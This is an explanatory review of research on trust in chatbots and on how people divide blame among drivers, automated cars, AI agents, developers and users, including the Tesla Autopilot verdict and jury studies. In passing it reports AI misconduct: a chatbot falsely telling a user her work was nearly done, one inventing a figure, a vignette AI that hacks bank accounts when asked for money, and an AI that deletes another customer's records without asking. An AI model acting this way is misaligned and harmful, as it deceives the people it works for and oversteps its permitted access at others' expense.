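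The researchers suggest that trust stayed the same because perceived competence did. This is plausible, but a trust game is a poor way to test it. Players who hand over points are mainly betting that the other player will return a fair share, which is closer to trust in motives than trust in competence.

Humanlike design increased the trust people reported in Brazil, but one version reduced it in Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly treat these results as exploratory. They compared three designs with the plainest one on six outcomes in each of six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. Around five would look significant at the usual threshold even if the designs had no effect.

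These results don't reproduce the extra trust in Iris, but Iris spoke aloud in a car that could crash, while the chatbot typed about everyday subjects such as food. The name and voice also made Iris seem smarter, whereas the chatbot's friendliness didn't change how intelligent people thought it was. Humanlike features may increase trust mainly when they make a machine seem better at the task, which would explain both results.

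People may also be less averse to an answer they can read than to an algorithm they have only heard about. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), Antoniou asked participants to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants didn't systematically favour the human answers. By contrast, the people who preferred human dating advice were clicking on adverts, so they had to choose an adviser before seeing any advice. Neither Antoniou nor Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked whether a machine should decide about parole or surgery, so their results don't overturn Bigman and Gray's.

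### Using a machine without trusting it

People can also rely on a chatbot they openly distrust. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits in 2025. One business owner, whom they call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using chatbots because she felt they had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult.

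Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered late in the conversation that it had invented a key figure. He wasn't put off. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people often keep using chatbots because they feel more capable with them, and that this feeling can outweigh concerns about errors.

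This is useful evidence that people can rely on a chatbot without trusting it, but the researchers chose people who already used chatbots every day, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. People can also keep using a chatbot without believing every answer. A lawyer in the study used chatbots for translation even though she knew their mistakes could look convincing. If she checks the important passages, she is relying on the chatbot only for a first draft.

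### Whether seeing agency causes trust

Colombatto and colleagues measured what people already believed about ChatGPT, so they can't show that seeing it as intelligent made anyone take its advice. Someone who had found ChatGPT useful might both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice for that reason. Bigman and Gray's breakdown of the acceptability gap has a similar problem. They randomly assigned people to read about a human or a machine, but not to see more or less mind in it. A person who disliked the idea of a computer granting parole could have given it low ratings on every question.

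Bigman and Gray did change the description of a mind in one further study, but it was the mind of a human officer ordering a drone strike. People found his decision more acceptable when the story gave him high rather than low agency (3.27 against 2.71) and high rather than low experience (3.24 against 2.76). Because the study changed the description, it is better evidence of cause and effect. However, an officer who is bad at thinking is also bad at his job, so competence could explain the difference for agency.

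Castelo and colleagues had some participants read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. All participants then considered using an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index, after reading that prices depend either on numerical indicators or on feelings and intuition. When the task seemed to depend on feelings, reading about humanlike abilities raised reliance from 0.22 to 0.41. When it seemed to depend on numbers, reliance was about the same either way, at 0.36 and 0.40. The humanlike abilities apparently increased reliance only when they seemed relevant to the task.

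None of these experiments changed only whether a machine seemed to make its own choices. The closest comparison is between the ordinary car and the unnamed self-driving car in Waytz and colleagues' simulator. People said they trusted the self-driving car more, but they were no calmer when it crashed. The self-driving car could also do more, so people may have trusted it more without seeing it as an agent. Some of the questions, such as how willing people were to give up control to the car, hardly made sense for the ordinary one.

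## Blame when a driver and a car share control

Many cars can now steer or brake by themselves while a person stays at the wheel, which is a form of shared control. If such a car hits someone, people have to work out whether the driver or the car failed, and their answers depend partly on what they think each could have done.

### From braking to supervising

Anti-lock brakes control very little, because they only adjust the brake pressure once the driver is braking. Lane keeping controls more. A camera tracks the painted lines, and software turns the wheel slightly when the car drifts towards one. The driver still chooses the lane and the speed, but the software determines when and how much to correct the steering.

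With an emergency system such as Toyota's Guardian, a person drives and the software can briefly override the driver's actions to avoid a crash. With Tesla's Autopilot, the software steers and controls the speed for miles at a time, while the person watches the road and has to take over if something goes wrong.

The person can also override the software by mistake. In one crash, a Tesla ran into a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that US crash investigators found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

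### When one driver errs and when both do

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five vignette experiments about cars with two drivers. The first driver's job was to drive, and the second's was to watch and step in if necessary. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course until the second swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the first driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second did nothing. In the early studies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

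When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, making the mistake raised a driver's blame rating by 64 points. Being human raised it by only 2 points, which wasn't a reliable difference after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

When a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. They also blamed a machine less for the same behaviour when it shared the car with a human than with another machine. A machine that drove towards a pedestrian got a blame score of 68 when a second machine was supposed to be watching it, but 57 when a human was. The table shows how many more blame points people gave a human than a machine when both had failed.

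| Study | People | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories, some with two humans or two machines | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories about a human and a machine | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas: hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Stories made to look like newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same articles, read by a nationally representative sample | 2.6 |

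The direction is the same each time, and Awad and colleagues count all of these as replications, but the difference is only 2.6 points out of 100 in the sample that best represents the American public. Studies 4 and 5 had the same design and took place two months apart, so the drop is most likely because different people took part. The first four studies recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Where the researchers recorded ages, half of these participants were 33 or younger, compared with a median age of 49 in the national sample. People probably tend to blame the human more, but the early studies make the tendency look stronger than it is in the general public.

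The researchers don't know why the machine gets less blame. They suggest that people may think a voluntary act explains a death better than a physical cause does, and may be unsure whether a machine's behaviour is a voluntary act or a physical cause. On this view, someone who thinks the car was only executing a rule will see the human as the only one who could have chosen otherwise. The idea is plausible, but nobody asked the participants how much agency they saw in the car.

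Awad and colleagues also predicted that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when both the driver and the car had failed, which would give the companies too little reason to improve their designs.

### Why taking over is hard

A person who has only been supervising is badly placed to act, although these stories treat the two failures as equal. A driver who is steering has to keep track of the road and the other cars, while someone watching software steer can lose track of them without any immediate consequence, and on a monotonous road their mind may wander before they notice. If the software then fails, they have to look up, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. At 62 miles per hour, a driver who needs three seconds for this travels more than 80 metres. Even drivers who are already steering often can't react in time, as the crashes in the US road safety agency's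 track experiment showed.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people make allowances for this. Each of 250 licensed drivers read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn. Robyn's car had driven itself without trouble for a long time when it encountered an unknown situation and prompted Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the story, Robyn had been paying full attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

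Participants understood that distraction made it harder to take over. The researchers' statistical model implies that they rated Robyn's ability to do so at about 75 out of 100 when Robyn was attentive, 45 after a short distraction and 37 after a long one. Yet they held a distracted Robyn more responsible than an attentive one, and whether Robyn had chosen to do something else or had drifted off made no significant difference. In the model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below Robyn's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below. Participants didn't assign more of the blame to either when Robyn was less able to act.

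Beckers and colleagues think responsibility should match a person's ability to control the car, so they see these judgements as a mistake. Being unable to react is a poor excuse for the driver who was reading the news, since people don't excuse a drunk driver for reacting slowly either.

The daydreaming driver is a better test, because nobody chooses to let their mind wander. But the researchers doubt participants paid much attention to this difference. As printed in the paper, the description of the longer daydream says it lasted "a few seconds", just like the short one.

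Participants' written reasons suggest that they were judging Robyn's earlier choice to use the car as well as the moment of the crash. Many said that using the car meant agreeing to supervise it, and that Robyn should have expected it to fail at some point. Only a few mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react, and those who did held Robyn less responsible. Most participants had rarely or never driven such a car, and the researchers hadn't told them how hard supervising one is. More of them might have made allowances if they had known this.

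### When the owner wrote the program

An owner whose car needs no supervision has no duty to step in, so people have less reason to blame them. McManus and Rutchick (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, asked people about a crash that was bound to kill either the man in the car or two construction workers. In different versions, he was driving an ordinary car, riding in a self-driving car programmed by the manufacturer, or riding in one he had programmed. People blamed him less when the car was in control, unless he had programmed it.

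When a car executes a programmed rule, the decision was made earlier, by whoever wrote the rule. Suppose a driver sets his car to protect him at any cost, and months later it hits workers to save him. He made that choice when he set the rule, even if he is asleep when the car hits them. If the manufacturer had written the same rule, the car would move in the same way, but the choice would be the manufacturer's.

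This reasoning covers only what the programmer decided. An owner who picks a destination and a following distance hasn't chosen whom the car will hit. What the person knew also matters. *Distributing Blame* extends the comparison to soldiers who hand their duties to robots.

*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) reports that people shifted blame to other parties when the driver or soldier was less involved in the harm or didn't know about the programming that led to it.

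In *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, participants in China and South Korea held occupants of private driverless cars and robotaxis more responsible for crashes than passengers in ordinary taxis, even though they didn't think the occupants had more control over the driving. They expected the occupants to foresee what could happen if they used a driverless car, much as Beckers and colleagues' participants expected of Robyn.

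### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) describes cases where a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or by design. She developed the idea from high-profile accidents and their news coverage. According to MIT Technology Review, media accounts of one such accident encouraged the belief that a sophisticated autopilot was not at fault, despite research showing that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency.

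A high blame score alone doesn't show that someone is in a moral crumple zone, because the person must also have had little control. The human in Awad and colleagues' stories could have swerved but didn't. Beckers and colleagues' stories fit the term better, especially the one about the attentive driver, whom people still held mainly responsible.

The first fatal collision between an automated test car and a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018, fits only partly. Neither Uber's car nor its backup driver reacted in time. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability and later charged the driver. She had been looking at her phone, neglecting a job she could have done. But Uber, not the driver, had decided to switch off the car's emergency braking and rely on her to stop it.

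### When people blame the machine more

Other experiments seem to show the opposite bias. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people in one study and 317 in another read about crashes caused by either a human or a machine driver. Overall, people blamed the machine more for the same mistakes. They also assigned less blame when the situation was complex. In the second study, drivers of both kinds averaged about 73 points of blame out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations and 47 in complex ones.

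In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people also blamed the automated car more in five of the six scenarios, but much less in the sixth. In an experiment with 2,647 people, Awad, Lagnado and colleagues found that people blamed automated cars more when the story gave no details of the accident.

Edmond Awad worked on studies with both results, which can be reconciled. Franklin and colleagues gave each driver sole control and compared a human in one crash with a machine in another, while Awad and Levine's group compared a human and a machine in the same crash. People can think a machine's mistake is worse than a human's and still blame the machine less when a human can share the blame. In the second of the five studies, a machine that drove alone scored 76, while one with a human supervisor scored 60.

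Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a result that is harder to fit in, because the cars were only partly automated. People judged the automation more harshly when it caused a crash than they judged the driver when the driver caused one. This comparison resembles the stories in which only one driver erred, where Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference between human and machine, so the two results seem to conflict.

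The duty to supervise could explain some, but not all, of the extra blame for humans. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm. But when Awad and colleagues made the machine the supervisor, its blame score was 53 for failing to correct a human's mistake and 68 for failing to correct another machine's.

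People can hold a machine partly responsible for an outcome even when it has no control of the car. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people read about a driver at a junction with poor visibility, whose assistant could only give advice by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. They still held the assistant partly responsible.

### The Tesla verdict

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a crash. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame and, in a passage quoted by Carscoops, that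 carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

The jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible and the driver, McGee, responsible for the rest, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

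Awad and colleagues' prediction about juries was half right. The jurors blamed the driver twice as much as the company, but they were not lenient with the company. One reason may be that they considered what Tesla had done long before the crash. According to Autoblog, they decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. Participants in the experiments had no such history to consider, because the machine in those stories failed only at the moment of the crash. The jurors also had to divide 100 percent of the blame between the parties, whereas participants could give both drivers a high score.

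A single verdict is limited evidence. This was the first time a federal jury had ruled on a fatal Autopilot crash, and Carscoops notes that Tesla usually wins such cases or settles them first.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the three states want the court to find for Tesla or order a new trial or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

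## Blame when an AI agent chooses the means

A self-driving car has a fairly narrow job, whereas people often give an AI agent a goal and let it choose how to reach it. If somebody tells an agent to make money and it steals, people could blame the person who asked, the company that built the agent, and perhaps the agent itself.

In the hacking story that Carro and Lagnado used in their five experiments, the AI chooses the means. A man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. In the first experiment, 50 people rated Henry's blame and the AI's blame separately, each from 0 to 100. They gave the AI 78 and Henry 45. About a quarter of their written explanations mentioned what somebody had intended or could have foreseen, and a fifth mentioned autonomy.

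The second experiment varied how much Henry left for the AI to decide. When he told the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at the bank, people gave him 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When he asked only for money and the AI chose hacking, he got 50 and the AI got 74. When he told the AI only about his political ambitions and the campaign funds he hoped to raise, and the AI chose both the goal of gaining influence and the means, he got 49 and the AI got 73.

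Blame shifted when the AI chose the means, and didn't shift further when it also chose the goal. With just over 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of about ten points. Still, the lack of any sign of one is surprising, because an AI that helps someone in a terrible way seems quite different from an AI that seeks power for itself.

Henry's average of 49 points is also odd, since he only talked about his plans. Ratings varied widely (the standard deviation was 35), so some people must have blamed him heavily and others hardly at all.

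### Discretion or intent

The story told people that the AI had made a choice. When Henry asked only for money, they read that the AI "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts. The experiment therefore shows where people place blame once they have been told that a machine decided something, but not whether they would have seen a decision in its behaviour without being told.

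The AI also had some discretion when Henry ordered the break-in, since it found the bank's security flaws and got past them without his help. The two versions differed mainly in who thought of committing a crime.

The result is harder to interpret because Henry's intentions and the AI's discretion both differ between the two versions of the story. In one, Henry orders a break-in to commit theft and is described as "a malicious user". In the other, he asks for money, which is not illegal, and the AI has more discretion. Either difference could have shifted the blame.

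Four versions of the story would separate them.

| | Henry names the method | The AI picks the method |
|---|---|---|
| Henry intends to steal | A: he tells the AI to break into accounts at the bank | B: he tells the AI to steal money any way it likes |
| Henry intends no harm | C: he tells the AI to collect his refunds with a program that, unknown to him, takes other customers' money | D: he asks the AI to make money quickly |

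If each letter stands for the average blame that people give the AI, the two effects are:

effect of discretion = ½ × [(B − A) + (D − C)]

effect of Henry's intent = ½ × [(C − A) + (D − B)]

The two effects add up to D − A. Carro and Lagnado measured only A, which was 47, and D, which was 74, so the total is 27 points, but nobody knows how those points divide. If B were 70 and C were 51, discretion would account for 23 points and intent for 4. If B were 51 and C were 70, discretion would account for 4 and intent for 23.

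Version C would be the hardest to write. The AI should know the same things in all four versions, including that the money belongs to other people, but if it does, readers may blame it for not warning Henry. The word "malicious" would also have to be removed.

### When the AI gives the instructions

In their third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

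| Story | Blame for the one who gave the instruction | Blame for the one who hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | Henry, 87 | AI, 47 |
| The AI tells Henry to hack the bank | AI, 57 | Henry, 87 |
| Henry asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | Henry, 50 | AI, 74 |
| The AI asks for money and Henry chooses hacking | AI, 26 | Henry, 94 |

An order to hack the bank excuses the AI far more than it excuses Henry. In both stories with such an order, whoever gives it intends a crime, but people blame the AI 40 points less than Henry for obeying. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can refuse an instruction and an AI can't. This would support the idea that discretion matters, though some of the gap is probably a general reluctance to blame machines, since people also blamed the AI 20 points less than Henry when each had chosen the crime.

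The increases in blame can't show that discretion matters more for a machine than for a man. When the hacker had chosen the crime rather than followed an order, blame rose by 27 points for the AI and only 7 for Henry, but Henry was already at 87 and had little room to rise. Each gained about half of the points still available.

The swapped stories are also rather strange, because the AI wants money to launch its own political campaign and the story calls it "rogue" when it orders the hack. A reader who finds this silly might put most of the blame on the one believable character. Another, more ordinary reason to blame the AI less for asking for money is that Henry could have closed the window.

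### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

The first three experiments left out the company that made the AI. When Carro and Lagnado added the company, they made it partly at fault. In the version where Henry orders the hack, the company's tests have shown that the AI can suggest ways to attack banks, but the company releases it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chooses hacking, the company hasn't tested it properly, and Henry goes grocery shopping while the AI works.

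People blamed the developer heavily in both versions, at 78 and 82 points. When Henry had ordered the hack, his own blame stayed at 88. When he had asked only for money, his blame fell to 36 points, from 50 in the story without a developer. It fell even though the new story made his behaviour worse, since the developer expected users to keep watch and he had gone out.

One possible reason is that participants thought somebody else's request could just as easily have set off an unsafe AI that a company had released. Their rating of how likely the hack would have been without Henry rose from 41 to 57 when the story included a careless developer.

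When another human was brought in, the AI's blame fell from 74 to 68. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but it also wasn't significantly different from the drop in Henry's blame. The results therefore don't quite support Carro and Lagnado's conclusion that bringing in another human affects only how people judge the other humans.

The fifth experiment gives another reason for doubt. It left out the developer and described the AI as two parts, a language model that turned Henry's request into steps and a tool that carried them out. When Henry had ordered the hack, the split made little difference. When the AI had chosen it, people gave the language model 70 points of blame, the tool 79 and Henry only 28. Henry had made the same innocent request and the story included no new person, yet his blame fell further than when the developer was included. The groups being compared were recruited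 separately, and the later ones were about eight or nine years older on average, so the exact sizes of the drops aren't reliable. But it looks as though giving people more things to blame can be enough to reduce Henry's blame, whether or not those things are human.

The tool's score is hard to explain if people blame whatever chose the means, because the language model did the planning. People may instead blame the part closest to the harm, and the tool moved the money. They may also not have separated the tool from the model, because in the story the tool acts "autonomously" and "the AI" as a whole chooses hacking. The gap was only nine points, so it doesn't support strong conclusions.

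### Blaming the programming

An average of 47 points for an AI that followed orders could mean that everyone blamed it moderately, or that some people blamed it a great deal and others thought the question made no sense. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found a good deal of this disagreement in three studies with 1,153 people.

In their first story, a company's AI rejects a job applicant called Taylor. In the others, a hospital's AI decides that Taylor can wait, despite symptoms of a heart attack or kidney failure. Eight hours later, Taylor either gets some medication or dies. Participants rated, from 0 to 6, how much they blamed the AI, its developer and its user (the company or hospital), and explained their answers.

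The researchers could classify the explanations of 993 people, and 443 of them mentioned the programming. One wrote that the system "was just acting based on how it was programmed". After adjusting for the other reasons people gave, those who reasoned this way blamed the AI about one point less than others did and the developer about half a point more. They blamed the user about as much as others did. People made the same "just code" argument about apologising chatbots, but here they could blame somebody else instead.

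Another 174 people rejected the idea of blaming a machine and gave the AI almost no blame. Those who thought the idea reasonable blamed the AI about as much as the developer and the user. Some of this is circular, because a person who has just given the AI a high score will naturally write that the system is to blame. The written explanations may therefore describe the ratings more than they explain them.

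Lima and colleagues tested whether beliefs about programming cause people to blame the AI less. They told some participants that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control people thought the developer had, and it made no significant difference to blame.

That result is puzzling because in Carro and Lagnado's study, a few sentences about the AI's initiative went with a large shift in blame. But those sentences described something startling that the AI had done and that its user hadn't asked for. The sentences in the hospital study described how the system had learned, which people may find hard to connect with a particular patient. People may need to see discretion in what a machine does before they stop thinking of it as programmed, and they can see little of it in a hospital system that prioritizes patients.

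Lima and colleagues also varied the reason the AI gave for rejecting Taylor, which was either that she lacked experience or that she was a woman. The sexist reason made people blame the developer and the user more, but it had little or no effect on blame for the AI. Prejudice would make a human recruiter's rejection worse, so this result suggests that people didn't see the reason as the AI's own in the way they would see a recruiter's. Many of them still blamed the AI, so at least some could blame it without thinking that it acted for reasons of its own.

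### A robot that got lucky

People usually blame someone more when carelessness ends in disaster than when nothing comes of it. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found signs of the opposite pattern for a robot.

In one study, 513 people learned about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "who can take his own decisions". Jarvis knew about the pollution in only some versions. Then either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

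Knowledge made by far the biggest difference to how much participants blamed the robot, the employee and the company. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain prevented the harm, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect.

The evidence that harm makes people blame a robot less is uneven. The drop in blame only just reached statistical significance when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and fell short when it didn't (p = .078). The study gives much stronger evidence that the outcome affected judgements of the robot differently from judgements of the others, so it is safer to say that harm widens the gap in blame between a robot and a person.

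Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that a serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. If nobody gets hurt, they have less need to find one and can blame the robot freely. This is plausible, but participants rated only Jarvis, not the farming company or whoever built the robot, so the study can't show whether people blamed either of them more when they blamed Jarvis less.

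Carro and Lagnado's results count slightly against this explanation. Their participants held a negligent developer responsible for a serious harm but still gave the AI 68 points.

The harm also seems to have affected what people thought the robot knew. When the story said outright that Jarvis knew about the pollution, people were less willing to agree that the robot knew than that the employee did, but only if somebody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer think that people blame the robot less because they see less knowledge in it. But people who don't want to blame a robot could equally be playing down what it knew. If so, low ratings of a machine's mind may sometimes result from the blame judgement rather than cause it.

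### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

A court can't make an AI pay, so Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked what happens to the fault people would assign to an AI if they could. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree and taught them a simplified legal test of fault, based on carelessness, causation and foreseeable harm. Each person then judged two of four cases in which someone had lost $100,000.

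In one case, a restaurant owner shares a server with the owner of an online electronics shop. The restaurant owner gives an AI the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the other man's files. The AI finds that the server is full and chooses to delete old order records without asking. Most of the records belong to the electronics shop, whose owner had ignored two emails advising him to make backups.

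The jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that provided the AI and the AI itself. About 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror gave the AI 65 percent for the deleted records because it acted "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35 percent but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

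People assigned the AI some of the fault in 37 percent of the judgements about the deleted records and 40 percent of those about a leaked novel. In the novel case, a friend of the author had uploaded the manuscript, and the AI later repeated long passages to strangers. Repeating memorised text involves far less choice than deciding which files to delete, so the similar figures suggest that people can fault an AI without seeing much discretion. The figures were 16 and 10 percent in the other two cases, where the AI hadn't clearly caused the harm.

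The jurors' views of AI in general didn't predict much either. They rated the planning and self-control of the AI systems they used in daily life, and the correlation between those ratings and the fault they assigned was only 0.12, with a margin of error that included zero. This rules out a strong link, but it is a poor test of whether discretion matters. Someone can think their own chatbot plans very little and still think an AI that wiped a server made a terrible decision.

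Next, the researchers told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three jurors each handled the AI's share differently, although they had all started by assigning 10 percent of the fault for the leaked novel to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all of it to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 |
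| Shared it out in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Moved fault away from the company | 25 | 30 | 45 |

To redistribute the AI's share of the blame proportionally, a juror multiplies each remaining party's share by 100 and divides by 100 minus the AI's share. With the AI's share at 15 percent, the victim's 10 percent becomes 100 × 10 ÷ 85, or about 12 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues say blame "leaks" when it goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had faulted the AI (73 percent) if the company should be held responsible for everything the AI did, as an employer often is for an employee. The figure falls to 27 percent if sharing the blame in proportion counts as neutral.

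The lower figure better shows how often jurors turned against the victim or the user, because a juror who keeps everybody's share in proportion hasn't changed their mind about anyone. But the higher figure matters to a company's lawyers, since even proportional sharing leaves the company with less than all of the AI's fault. Where courts deduct the victim's share of the fault from the payment, the juror who raised it from 10 to 25 percent would cut the compensation from $90,000 to $75,000. When the extra fault goes to the user, the result can resemble Elish's moral crumple zone.

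Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect the full amount they are owed from any company or user who was careless with generative AI. This would help a victim when the user at fault has no money, but not when jurors shift the fault to the victim.

One objection is that jurors might then invent some fault for a rich company. The researchers tested this by showing jurors how their percentages would turn into payments under various legal rules. Jurors rarely changed their answers enough to trigger a different payout. But one raised the company's share from 10 to 51 percent, just enough to make it liable for everything, and justified this by citing promises that the story never said the company had made.

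### Whether blame is a fixed sum

The mock jurors had to assign percentages that totaled 100, so they could fault the AI only by faulting someone else less. The jurors in the Tesla trial faced the same limit. When people can rate each party separately, the total blame they assign isn't fixed. In the story where the AI chose hacking, adding a developer raised the total by more than 60 points.

People who blame the machine don't necessarily blame its makers less. Lima and colleagues found that participants who stressed the AI's own role blamed it far more than others did, and also blamed the developer slightly more. They didn't blame the user any more or less. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who thought an AI had behaved badly also blamed the person using it. "You can always just walk away," one of them said of a user who kept arguing with an AI. Others blamed the programmer.

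But these are correlations, and some people may blame everybody more. By contrast, in a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo that Carro and Lagnado cite, seeing a mind in an AI increased blame for the AI and made people hold the human less accountable.

Carro and Lagnado's main result also doesn't show whether blaming an AI reduces the blame people receive. Henry's blame fell by 37 points as the AI's rose by 27, but the story had also changed so that he no longer asked for a crime, which could itself explain the drop. A better experiment would give everyone the same story and separate rating scales. One group would rate Henry and the developer, and a second group of the same size would rate the AI as well. If blaming an AI reduces the blame people receive, the second group should give Henry or the developer lower ratings.

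Henry would probably benefit from blaming the AI, at least when he had asked only for money, since describing the AI as two parts took more than 20 points of blame off him. The developer might not benefit, because people gave it 82 points even when they could also blame the AI. A company has more to gain in court, where the shares of blame must add up to 100 and the AI's share has to fall on someone who can pay or on the victim.

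## How users behave when they instruct a machine by rule or by goal

Henry, whose AI robbed a bank when he asked it for money, is an invented character. Real people also have to choose how much to spell out when they give a machine a task, and they sometimes gain if it behaves badly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) let people earn small amounts of real money by having a machine cheat for them, and varied how they could instruct it.

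### The die-roll task

Each participant watched the same ten die rolls on a screen and received one US cent for every point reported, whatever the die had shown. The rolls added up to 35, so reporting them honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

Economists have used versions of this die-roll task in hundreds of studies, and cheating in it predicts behaviour such as dodging fares on public transport. In many versions, only the participant sees the die. In this study, the rolls appeared on the researchers' own screen, which tends to make people more honest but lets the researchers see exactly who lied.

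In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. Study 2 had 801 people and the same design, except that people offered a program could decline it and report the rolls themselves.

### One roll, three interfaces

Suppose the die shows a 3 and the user would like the program to report a 6, for an extra 3 cents.

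The rule interface asks the user to enter a number for each face of the die. To get the 3 cents, they have to write down the lie by entering a 6 next to the 3.

With the training interface, the user picks one of three sets of example data. Each set lists ten rolls but only five reports. In one set the reports match the rolls, in another they are sometimes too high, and in the third they are always 6. If the user picks the third set, the program will probably turn the 3 into a 6, but it might not, because it adjusts new rolls partly at random. The user has seen false reports and chosen them as the example to follow, but hasn't written any.

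With the goal interface, the user sets a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program converts the setting into a target total between 35 and 60, then changes randomly chosen reports until they add up to that total. At the profit end, the program changes the 3 to a 6 without the user specifying either number.

| How people reported | Stayed honest | 95% range, Study 1 | 95% range, Study 2 |
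|---|---|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The Study 2 figures for the three programs cover only people who chose to use them.

The dial gives the program less discretion than it seems to. Ten reports can add up to 60 only if every one is a 6, so choosing "maximize profit" fixes each report as firmly as writing six "report 6" rules. At settings in between, the program does determine which rolls to inflate, but it picks them at random rather than for a reason. The interfaces therefore differ much more in what the user has to specify than in how much the program can decide.

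### Profiting without stating the lie

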